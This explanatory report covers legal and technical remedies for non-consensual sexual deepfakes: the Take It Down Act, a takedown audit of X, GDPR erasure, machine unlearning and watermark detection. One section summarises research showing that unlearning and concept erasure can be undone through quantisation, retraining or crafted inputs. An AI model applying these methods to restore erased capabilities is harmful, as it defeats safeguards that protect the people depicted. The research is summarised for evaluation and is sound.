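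Some lawmakers have targeted the tools used to make the images. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick, who runs the technology-policy site Techdirt, condemned nudification apps but thought the law far too broad to survive a constitutional challenge. The European Union's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

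### Enforcement since May 2026

The week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On the day of the deadline, the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can complain about platforms that ignore a valid removal request or offer no way to make one. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and in October it announced *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), a December event for librarians.

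As of early December 2026, the FTC appears to have brought no lawsuits and imposed no fines under Section 3. Its closest case is a suit against Digital Forensics, a company that sells help to sextortion victims. The FTC (2026) accuses the company of misleading victims into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A court temporarily halted the company's activities in October. The case relies on ordinary rules against deception.

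Prosecutors have moved faster than the FTC by seizing websites. In June the Justice Department seized sites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 more, which held sexual imagery of 1,200 people, as Cole (2026) reported in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*. A seizure takes down everything on a site at once, including pictures of people who don't know the site exists. But prosecutors choose which sites to seize, and both operations involved sites known for celebrities. Someone whose picture is on an ordinary forum among thousands of harmless posts still has to request its removal.

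Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran the only published check of compliance. It reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May, and found some way to report synthetic intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. On five of the 16, including Bluesky and Twitch, it found no form that worked without logging in, though two of those companies said they would add one on 19 May. On the other three, a person without an account would have to open one to report her picture. Indicator also cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that ads for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results.

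Nobody appears to have published a test of whether platforms remove images within 48 hours. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* reported in May that all the major platforms had set up a process, but that advocates couldn't see how the companies decided what to take down. Omny Miranda Martone, who heads the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, expected that lawsuits would be needed to reveal this.

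### The audit of X

The best evidence on whether legal pressure changes what platforms do comes from an experiment that University of Michigan researchers ran in 2024, before the Act existed. At the time, a woman who wanted X to remove a nude picture of herself could report it under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity or file a copyright complaint under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The DMCA protects platforms from copyright lawsuits if they promptly remove infringing material after a valid complaint.

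For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues used AI to generate nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and checked with facial-recognition software and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture ten times on X, making 50 posts from ten new accounts. They reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity, in nearly the same words. In both messages, the sender said they did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately, but in one they claimed to own the photo's copyright and in the other to be the person in it. The copyright message also needed some legal wording, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short version.

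They watched the posts for three weeks after the last report.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | Still online after three weeks |
| What happened to the posting accounts | X temporarily suspended all five and emailed them the complaint | Nothing |

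In a preliminary test, the researchers also posted the same picture twice and reported one post. X removed only the reported post, even when the same account had posted both. The Act's clause on identical copies addresses this failure.

Because the same five pictures went through both forms, the difference can't come from what the pictures showed. Li Qiwei, the lead author, told Hindi (2026) in an interview for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The result is strong evidence that X treated the two kinds of report very differently, but weaker evidence of why. The copyright form also asked for more information, and X seems to have handled the copyright complaints in batches, removing all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other.

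Copyright is still not a good remedy, despite the audit's findings. It normally belongs to whoever took the photo, so a woman photographed by somebody else has no claim, and the person shown in a deepfake usually didn't make it. X also gives the complainant's full name and street address to the person who posted the picture, who may be the person she fears.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to the Take It Down Act. The researchers tested only X, in 2024, using only pictures of young white women. Each post had about eight views, so they couldn't see how X treats a picture that is spreading quickly. The legal risks under the two laws also differ. A platform that ignores a copyright complaint can lose its legal protection and be sued by any copyright owner, while one that ignores a Take It Down request faces enforcement only by the FTC, which has yet to bring a case. The audit therefore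 supports the idea that platforms respond to legal risk, but it doesn't show that the risk from the FTC is large enough to make them remove images. Repeating the experiment with the option X now has for reporting content under the Act would answer much of the question.

### The work that falls on survivors

Li also led the interviews with 13 Americans described earlier, held between April and August 2025, before platforms had to comply. The team selected many people who had dealt with several platforms and recruited partly through an advocacy group, so these cases are probably harder than average. Two people were still reporting pictures when they were interviewed. The others who gave a time said it took anywhere from several hours to two or three years before they could stop reporting.

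Someone stole one participant's photos and set up an impersonation account on Instagram and a website soliciting sex from the participant's followers. Instagram's reporting form allowed only one choice among impersonation, harassment and sexual content, so the participant searched the internet to find out which worked best. The participant then reported the account every day, and 10 or 15 friends reported it too. Instagram disabled it for three days.

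Another participant learned one website's procedure, then found the picture on a second site with a different procedure. Tumblr had left her picture up for two weeks, and by then people had downloaded and shared it so often that she felt "there was no coming back from that". She thought platforms should hide a reported picture while they review it. The Act doesn't require this, though hiding the picture at once would reduce a platform's risk of missing the deadline.

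The participant mentioned earlier, who could report stolen photos only by taking screenshots of them, filled out Google's removal form roughly every 48 to 72 hours because the websites kept uploading the pictures again. The participant's experience would have been much the same if every company involved had met a 48-hour deadline each time, because the people running the websites wanted the pictures online.

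The Act and the FTC's guidance would help with some of this. A deadline would have helped at Tumblr, and people should no longer have to report each identical copy on the same platform. The FTC also advises platforms to give every request a tracking number and tell the person what they decided, which would address the silence that participants complained about most. The person shown still has to search for the pictures, report them on each new site and check whether they have returned. Li told Hindi that policymakers should address this burden next.

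Platforms could do more to help without another law. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* (Branum, 2025), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, recommends reporting forms that don't require an account or make people look at the picture again, followed by links to helplines and legal aid. Fontana and colleagues suggest that platforms also look for repeated targeting of the same person. That would help someone whose harasser keeps generating new pictures, which can't be found with hashes of earlier pictures or searches for identical copies.

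### When a public body makes the request

Other countries have public services that send removal requests on the victim's behalf. South Korea opened its Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center in 2018. Its staff counsel victims, search for copies of a picture, ask websites to delete them and check whether they reappear, which is most of the work the American interviewees did alone. The number of victims it helped with synthetic or edited images more than tripled in 2024, to 1,384.

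Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online-safety regulator, can order a platform, a hosting company or the person who posted an intimate image to remove it within 24 hours, and can seek penalties if they refuse. The victim reports to one office, which decides whether to request removal informally or order it.

INHOPE is a network of 57 hotlines in 52 countries that deal with child sexual abuse material. Each hotline assesses the material reported to it and passes it to the police and the hosting company, or to the hotline in the country where the material is stored.

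| Service | Whose pictures | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's support centre | Adults and children | 10,305 people helped in 2024, with about 300,000 acts of deletion support |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Adults and children | Removal in up to 98% of image-abuse cases, by its own account |
| INHOPE hotlines | Children only | In 2025, 10% of items removed within a day, 21% in two to seven days and 69% later |

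These figures are not enough to rank the three services. The South Korean figure measures the amount of work done rather than the success rate. The Australian figure does not include removal times, and the regulator's success probably depends on how many of its cases involve large platforms that answer its letters.

The INHOPE figures are discouraging because this material is illegal almost everywhere and raises no question of consent. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* shows that hosting companies received 76% of the reports on the same day, so much of the delay came after the hotlines had sent them. INHOPE attributes slower work with the police to the growing share of forums and to uncooperative hosting locations, which may also explain some of the slow removals. It warns that members record the times by hand and that the actual times may be shorter.

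A hotline in the country where the material is stored seems to speed up removal a great deal. INHOPE says one can cut removal times from up to 41 days to as little as 1.4 days. Those figures are extremes, so the typical gain must be smaller, and countries with hotlines may also have more cooperative hosting companies.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that host users' content to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it. They must also work to prevent certain offences, including intimate image abuse, and Ofcom's hash-matching rule is based on that duty. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It examines whether a company's systems are adequate and doesn't rule on individual complaints, so if X ignores a woman's report, she can give Ofcom evidence but can't ask it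 to order the removal.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires every host to let people report illegal content and to deal with reports in a timely way, but it sets no fixed deadline. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also reduce "systemic risks", which include gender-based violence. *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, by the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, points out that what counts as illegal depends partly on national law, and that a sexual deepfake was not yet a criminal offence in itself in Germany at the time of writing. The group also says that platforms often ignored its reports of nudify apps, and that X refused it data it needed to study the problem. Data protection law may give people a separate route, since the EU's highest court held a marketplace responsible for personal data in a user's advertisement in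 its 2025 Russmedia judgment.

### Wrongful removals and encrypted messages

Many American critics of the Take It Down Act support its aim but expect people to misuse it. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls it "a weapon of mass censorship". Pfefferkorn points out in her Techdirt article that platforms have only 48 hours to decide, that the Act sets no penalty for bad-faith requests, and that users whose posts disappear have no right to appeal. She told Indicator that the platforms' incentive is to "remove it, remove it, remove it". She worries most about trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

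The law offers some protection against wrongful removals. A request is valid only if it concerns an intimate picture, so a platform can refuse one about an unflattering article or an ordinary photograph. Platforms are immune from liability for a removal only where circumstances make it apparent that the picture was published unlawfully, and the FTC can punish them only for failing to comply "reasonably". But a platform risks a $53,088 penalty for wrongly refusing a request and almost nothing for wrongly removing a sex worker's own video, so a company with thousands of requests and little time will probably remove images in doubtful cases.

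Some of this imbalance is justified, because a lawful picture removed by mistake can go back up, while a woman whose fake nude stays up for two weeks can't recover the copies people made in the meantime. That is a good reason to remove images first, but not to leave out an appeal afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act generally lets users contest a removal, and requires platforms to suspend processing notices from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. Congress could add both safeguards without extending the 48-hour deadline.

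The interview study includes an example of how far a platform may go to avoid legal risk. The participant whose picture Tumblr had left up spent years trying to have it removed and prepared to sue. In 2018, Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking, and Tumblr responded by banning all nudity. The ban removed her picture, along with much lawful material that people had posted of themselves.

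Selective enforcement is another concern. Pfefferkorn expects that platforms close to the Trump administration, especially X, may face few consequences whatever they do, while others hurry to look compliant. The FTC has not yet acted against anyone under Section 3, so its record can't confirm or refute this. Pfefferkorn has asked platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject as invalid, how quickly they act and how many removals they reverse. These numbers would help both sides by showing false requests as well as slow responses, but the Act does not require companies to publish them.

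The other dispute concerns private messages. Congress exempted email but not messaging apps, and the FTC lists messaging services among those the Act may cover. Services with end-to-end encryption can't see their users' pictures, and digital-rights groups fear these services will respond by weakening the encryption or scanning pictures on people's phones.

The wording gives those services some room to argue that the duty doesn't cover private messages. The duty applies to pictures that someone has "published", which doesn't seem to describe a message between two people, and to "known" copies, which an encrypted service can't find on its own. A recipient could report the picture from their own phone, though, which would give the company a copy without breaking the encryption. No court has ruled on these questions yet. The services may receive few removal requests anyway, because a valid request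 must include the picture's location, and Indicator notes that many synthetic nudes circulate through disappearing messages in private groups, where the person shown can't see them.

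## Can a person be erased from search results or from an AI model?

The Take It Down Act deals with intimate pictures on platforms. In Europe a person can also use data protection law, which covers almost any organisation that holds information about them, including search engines and AI developers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, and Britain kept that right after leaving the EU. Erasure works fairly well for search results but is much harder to apply to a trained model, and it does little about a fake that somebody makes by uploading the person's photo.

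### The right in Article 17

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a person demand that a "controller" delete data about them. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, such as a company, a school or the owner of a website. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request:

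- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person successfully objects to the use of the data;
- the controller has used the data unlawfully;
- another law requires the controller to erase it;
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

A woman whose colleague has posted a fake nude of her would normally seek erasure on the ground that her personal data was used unlawfully. Wrong information about a person is still personal data, so the picture counts even though it is fake.

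A controller can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, for archives or research, or for legal claims. The first exception protects a newspaper that names a politician in a scandal, but it would rarely protect a fake nude. The controller normally has a month to reply and can extend this to three, compared with 48 hours under the American law. If the data is already online, organisations must also take reasonable steps, such as telling other websites that the person wants links and copies removed, according to the European Commission.

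In 2025, 32 data protection authorities asked organisations how they handle erasure, and 764 replied. Most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Seventeen authorities found organisations whose procedures were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. Some organisations thought letting customers close their accounts was enough, and many ignored backup copies without giving a reason. More than half of those that replied were public bodies, so we can learn little from the survey about forums or AI companies.

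### Delisting from search results

The modern right to be forgotten grew out of the 2014 *Google Spain* case. When people searched for a Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, by name, Google showed them newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a search engine is itself a data controller. As Manatt's *Remember the Right to Be Forgotten* recounts, the court found the links about his debts "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". Google had to drop them from results for his name, but the newspaper could keep the notices online. The court applied a 1995 directive, and its judgment anticipated the right later set out in the GDPR, according to Taylor Wessing's *The evolution of the EU's right to be forgotten*.

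Under EU law, a person can ask Google to remove pages from the results of searches for their name, which is called delisting. The person sends Google the address of each page and explains what is wrong with it. Google weighs the request against any public interest in keeping the page in the results, and the person can complain to a national authority if Google refuses. A delisted page may still appear in other searches. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law doesn't require search engines to delist pages worldwide. In 2022 it ruled that a person who says a page is false must give evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate, but doesn't need a court judgment first.

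By early 2018 Google had received about 655,000 removal requests covering almost 2.5 million links, and had removed 43.4% of the links, according to Fortune (2018). About 1% of requesters accounted for a fifth of the links, according to Manatt. In Poland, *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (Polskie Radio, 2026) reports about 24,200 requests in 2025, up from 13,800 the year before, and says Google approves about half. The article connects the growing problem with AI, but its figures don't separate AI-generated material from ordinary false stories and outdated business records, so they don't show how often Google removes sexual fakes. A woman asking Google to delist a fake nude should have a much stronger case than the average requester, because the public has no legitimate interest in seeing it.

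Google has a separate process for sexual images, which people outside Europe can also use. In July 2024 it announced that when it removes an explicit fake at somebody's request, it will also try to filter explicit results from similar searches about that person and remove duplicates of the picture. It lowers the ranking of sites that have had many such pages removed. Google said ranking changes made that year had reduced people's exposure to explicit images in these searches by more than 70%, but outsiders can't check the figure.

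The separate process should scale much better than ordinary delisting, which requires a woman whose picture is on 200 pages to find and submit 200 addresses. A filter on searches for her name can cover pages she hasn't found, including new pictures that no hash list contains. It would help most when an employer or a new acquaintance looks her up, but it doesn't stop people from seeing the picture if they already know the site or receive it in a private group.

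### Russmedia and checks before publication

On 1 August 2018 somebody posted an advertisement falsely offering a woman's sexual services on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. It included her phone number and photos copied from her social media accounts, as Euronews (2025) reported. Russmedia deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it and kept it online. A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000. A higher court reversed the decision because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and the next court asked the CJEU for guidance.

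The CJEU ruled in December 2025 that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, along with the person who posted it. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) sets out what the operator of an online marketplace must do:

1. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, a category that includes information about a person's sex life.
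2. It must check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes.
3. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies.
4. It must take technical and organisational measures to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements.

The operator can't avoid these duties by relying on the EU rules that protect hosts from liability for what their users post. The court's reasoning fits the facts well, since the woman couldn't get the advertisement off the internet even though Russmedia had responded very quickly.

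The Russmedia judgment could matter a great deal for synthetic nudes if it applies beyond marketplaces. In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, Woods (2025) explains that the court treated Russmedia as a controller partly because its terms let it copy, modify and pass on users' content, and because it allowed anonymous advertisements. Many social networks have similar terms and allow anonymous posts. Woods thinks the reasoning could extend to ordinary posts and to intimate images shared without consent. She adds that a claim about somebody's sex life counts as sensitive data even if it is false, so a platform couldn't defend hosting a fake nude by pointing out that it is fake.

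A check before publication can stop the first copy of a new picture, unlike hash matching and removal requests, even if the woman doesn't know the picture exists. But the platform has to recognise sensitive content among everything people upload and then find out who is posting it. Conventus Law argues that most platforms receive far too much content to check it in advance, and Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* questions whether small companies could do this. The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had proposed a narrower duty to verify advertisers' identities.

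The difficulty depends on the type of site. On a pornography site nearly every upload is sensitive, so the operator could ask every uploader for proof of identity and consent. Pornhub has accepted uploads only from verified users since December 2020. A general social network would first have to find the few sensitive posts among millions, using the same classifiers that produce many false alarms. It might also have to end anonymous posting for some kinds of content, which would harm people who have good reasons to hide their names.

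Several legal questions remain open. EU law forbids governments from making hosts carry out "general monitoring" of everything their users post. The court held that these checks are not general monitoring, but Woods points out that it did not explain why. The protection for hosts has also moved into the Digital Services Act, with different wording. British courts may consider the judgment but don't have to follow it.

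### Does a trained model contain personal data?

A search engine can remove a link because it keeps a list of them, but a trained model has no such list. During training, a developer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text or images well. If those parameters count as personal data, a person may be able to demand erasure from the model itself.

The Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argues that these models do not store personal data. It uses the invented name Mia Müller as an example. Before training, software splits the name into fragments, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", that also occur in other words. The model learns how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context, and the authority concludes that this describes language rather than a particular woman.

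The authority accepted that researchers have extracted training text from some models, but argued that such attacks take more skill, money and access to training data than the law considers reasonable for identifying somebody. On this view, a person can demand that a company correct or erase its chatbot's inputs and outputs, but has no such right over the model. A company may also lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully.

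The EDPB took a different position five months later in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of somebody extracting a person's data from it and the likelihood of a query producing that data, even by accident, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use.

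Some models fail this test by design. The EDPB's example is a speech model trained further on one person's recordings to imitate their voice. An add-on file trained on a woman's photos so that an image model can draw her on request looks like the same case. She would have a strong argument that a website offering the file must delete it, even if the site held no pictures of her.

The EDPB's approach seems more convincing. A compressed photo doesn't store the original pixels either, but it still shows a person. The Hamburg authority answered a similar comparison, with encryption, by observing that no key can restore a model's whole training set. That is true, but a person seeking erasure needs to know only whether her own data can come out. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*, as quoted in PPC Land's *Large language models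 qualify as personal data*, similarly argues that "the format in which information is encoded is irrelevant" to whether it is personal data.

Later decisions have moved mostly towards the EDPB's view, though none settles the question. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. In copyright cases, a Munich court has treated song lyrics memorised by a model as copies held in the model. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* describes the second ruling, from 31 July 2026. The rulings don't apply the GDPR, but they reject the idea that a model can't hold a copy of something because it stores only numbers. Simmons & Simmons expects the CJEU to have the final word (*Do LLMs actually store data?*).

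According to Pinsent Masons, the CJEU ruled in a case about an EU banking body that the same data may be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on whether the holder can identify anyone from it. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, finds the same approach in the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation. A developer that keeps its training data might therefore have to erase a person's data, while a small company that runs the same model might not.

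Regulators have so far had little success enforcing the GDPR against generative AI. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

### Keeping data out, and taking it out afterwards

Leaving a person out is easiest before training starts. The EDPB's 2024 opinion suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, so that people can exercise their rights. It also suggests keeping a list of people who don't want their data collected from particular sites. But few people know that they are in a dataset. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, accepts that a developer may not have to inform each person if this is impossible or takes disproportionate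 effort.

*Google Spain* has also helped developers. Freshfields (2025) describes how a Cologne court allowed Meta to train AI on public posts and relied on *Google Spain* when it considered sensitive data that users had posted about other people. A search engine can't check every page in advance, so its duties over such data depend largely on someone making a request. If the same applies to training, a woman whose ex-partner has posted about her health has to find out and object.

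Once training is over, a developer has three main options.

**Full retraining** means deleting the person's data and training the model again from the beginning. It is the only one of the three methods certain to remove the data's influence, and it costs as much as the original training. A developer could save up requests and apply them to its next model, which it would train anyway. It would still have to find every page about the person, including copies and pages that don't give her full name.

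**Approximate unlearning**, the usual form of machine unlearning, adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Ordinary training changes the parameters to reduce the model's prediction error. A simple form of unlearning reduces this quantity instead:

error on other data − λ × error on the person's data

The minus sign trains the model to get worse at predicting the person's data, and the first term preserves its other abilities. The number λ sets the balance between them, so a value that is too high makes the model worse at everything, while one that is too low leaves the data in the model.

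**Output filtering** leaves the model alone. Software checks each request or answer and blocks those that contain, for example, a particular name.

Tests of unlearning show that the information often remains in the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that after unlearning, language models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Quantising the models, which means rounding each parameter to save memory, raised the share to 83%. People routinely quantise models to run them on small computers. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that they often rounded to the same values as before unlearning.

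Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other forgotten facts that could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. This is strong evidence that the unlearning methods had hidden the facts rather than removed them, because the retraining did not include the tested answers.

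Image models have a similar weakness. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Pham, Marshall and colleagues examined seven methods for removing concepts, such as an artist's style or a famous person's face, from an image model. They recovered erased concepts after each of the seven methods, without changing the model's parameters, by finding strings of numbers that a user could feed to the model in place of a name.

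All three attacks assume more access than an ordinary customer has, since someone who can use a chatbot only through a website can't round its parameters or train it further. Unlearning may therefore be enough to stop a company's own service from repeating a private person's address, especially alongside a filter. An attacker with an open-weight model has the same access these researchers had. People may also keep using the version from before the unlearning.

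Regulators can go further than any of these methods. The EDPB's 2024 opinion states that if a model was trained unlawfully, an authority may order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible and the order would be proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. In the United States, the FTC used a similar power in 2021 when it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. European authorities do not appear to have ordered the deletion of a large generative model, and they are unlikely to do so over one person's complaint because the order must be proportionate.

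### When the photo arrives with the request

All of this assumes that the model learned something about the person during training. That is realistic for an actress with thousands of captioned photos online, since users can get her face by typing her name. It can also be true of a private person whose details appear on many web pages. But when a chatbot makes false statements about someone, the model may have invented them rather than learned them.

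The woman in the nudify example is in a different position because the model's training data probably never included her. The model learned what bodies look like from pictures of other people, and it takes her face, pose and surroundings from the photo her colleague uploads. Even if the developer removed every trace of her from the training data, the app would return much the same fake. Most of the Grok abuse on X worked this way. Voice imitation often does too, since some tools need only a short recording of the person.

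| Measure | If the model learned about her in training | If somebody uploads her photo | Work for each further person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Removes what the model learned, if the developer finds all the data | No effect | Small if the developer waits for its next model |
| Approximate unlearning | Hides it from most users, but people with the model's files may recover it | No effect | Another round of adjustment, which may make the model worse |
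| Filter on her name | Blocks ordinary requests on the company's own service | Works only if the request names her | One more entry on a list, which also affects people with the same name |
| Order to delete the model | Removes everyone's data from the copies the company controls | Stops the service until it finds another model | None, but an authority must first find a serious breach |

A developer could instead remove the model's ability to make nudes of anyone, which would protect everybody without needing a list of names. This is a safety measure rather than the erasure of one person's data, and Pham and colleagues' results suggest that people who have the model's files could often undo it.

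Even on the Hamburg authority's narrow view, the uploaded photo and the generated picture are personal data, so the woman can ask the app's operator to erase both under data protection law. If she wants to preserve the evidence first, Article 18 of the GDPR lets her ask the operator to keep unlawfully used data but stop using it. These rights help her only if she knows which app her colleague used and its operator responds.

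An authority can act without waiting for the person harmed. In October 2025 the Italian regulator ordered the company behind Clothoff, a well-known nudify app, to stop processing the data of people in Italy with immediate effect. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the order doesn't protect people in other countries.

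## How do watermarks and provenance records help the person depicted?

Erasing data does little for a woman whose employer has already seen a fake nude of her and believes it is real. She needs evidence that software made the picture. Some AI companies now mark their tools' output by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a signal in the picture. Such a mark can show that a picture is synthetic and point to the tool that made it. It also lets a host recognise a new fake that is not on any hash list. However, many fakes never carry a mark, and many marks are lost before anyone checks for them.

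### Signed records and hidden signals

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that shows how and with what tool somebody made it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its records are known to the public as Content Credentials. They work as follows:

1. The AI tool writes a short record with details such as its own name, the time, and whether it generated or edited the picture.
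2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that belongs to the company.
4. Anyone's software can later check the signature and recompute the hash. If somebody has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

A valid record is strong evidence because a forger would need the company's secret key. But records are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots can remove or break them, so someone who shares a screenshot of a fake may remove its record without meaning to.

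A watermark is a hidden signal in the output itself, so it can survive a screenshot. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used one, Google DeepMind's SynthID. One neural network makes changes to a finished picture that are too slight for people to see, and another has learned to recognise them. The version Google offers to partners can also hide a 136-bit code in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, enough to indicate which model or customer produced it.

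OpenAI has used both watermarks and provenance records for images since May 2026, because the records hold more detail and the watermarks last longer. A watermark can also carry a number that points to a copy of the record in a database, so software can recover the record after a screenshot has removed it.

Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID by May 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). In early October it opened a website where anyone can check a picture, video or recording for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Apple will follow.

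When a woman uploads a fake to Google's check, "Watermark detected" means that an AI tool using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" is inconclusive, because the picture may come from a tool without SynthID or may have lost its watermark. The check requires her to send the nude picture to a company, a step that StopNCII deliberately avoids. Google deletes the file afterward but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours.

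### How sure is a match?

Detecting a watermark is a statistical test. For example, in *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) at Meta and the French institute Inria trained an image model to embed a secret string of 48 ones and zeros in every picture it made. To test a picture, a detector reads 48 bits from it and counts how many match the secret string.

An unmarked picture should agree on about 24 of the 48 bits by chance, as if somebody had tossed a coin for each bit. A marked picture should agree on nearly all of them, but cropping or compression may damage a few. The detector therefore accepts a picture with, say, 41 or more correct bits. Of the 2^48 possible strings, 87,825,941 have at least 41 bits in common with the secret one, so the chance that an unmarked picture passes is

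87,825,941 ÷ 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10^-7

That is about 3 in 10 million, or roughly 300 false alarms in a billion unmarked pictures. The threshold can be stricter or looser:

| Correct bits required, out of 48 | Damaged bits allowed | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 12 | about 360,000 |
| 38 | 10 | about 31,000 |
| 41 | 7 | about 310 |
| 44 | 4 | fewer than 1 |

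Finding out which user made a picture requires a stricter threshold. If a company gives each of 100,000 users a copy of the model with its own string, an unmarked picture has 100,000 chances to match one by accident. With a threshold of 41, about 3% of unmarked pictures would match a user's string. Fernandez and colleagues raised the threshold to prevent this. They estimated they could then identify the right user out of 100,000 for 98% of unaltered pictures, but for only 40% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. They found no case in which the test identified the wrong user.

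All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the bits of unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds only on average over all the secret strings, or keys, that a company might have chosen. In practice a company chooses one key and uses it for everything. Suppose that 90% of keys never raise a false alarm and the other 10% wrongly flag one picture in ten. The average false alarm rate is the advertised 1%, but a company that chose one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%.

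Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, but the actual rate exceeded 40% in the worst cases. Their examples are SynthID's text watermark on computer code and Stable Signature on screenshots of web pages. Stable Signature had a false-alarm rate above 1.5% for 11.9% of its keys on the type of picture where it did worst. That share rose to 26.4% when the researchers adjusted each key's threshold using ordinary photos and then tested other types of picture.

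They did not test SynthID's image watermark, but Gowal and colleagues recommend setting its threshold in a similar way, by measuring a sample of unmarked pictures. It may therefore have the same weakness when people upload pictures unlike those in the sample.

Dao and colleagues solve this by demanding much stronger evidence than the advertised rate seems to require. For a 1% target, they used a threshold of 0.0025%. No key they tested then had a false alarm rate above 1.5%, and the image detectors still caught at least 99.9% of marked pictures. Their theorem also implies that, under the 41-bit test, a randomly chosen Stable Signature key has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging more than about 3 pictures in 10,000. A match at that rate would still be good evidence about one disputed picture, but a host that checks a billion uploads could get 300,000 false alarms instead of 300.

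### What the person depicted gains

Watermarks and provenance records most clearly help the person depicted by proving to a sceptical employer, school or police officer that an image is AI-generated. One woman whose photo Grok altered feared her employer's reaction, and a mark that anyone could check would have helped her. She could also have shown the original photo, which may persuade people more easily than a test result. A mark matters most when the person can't find the original, or when the fake doesn't closely follow any one photo.

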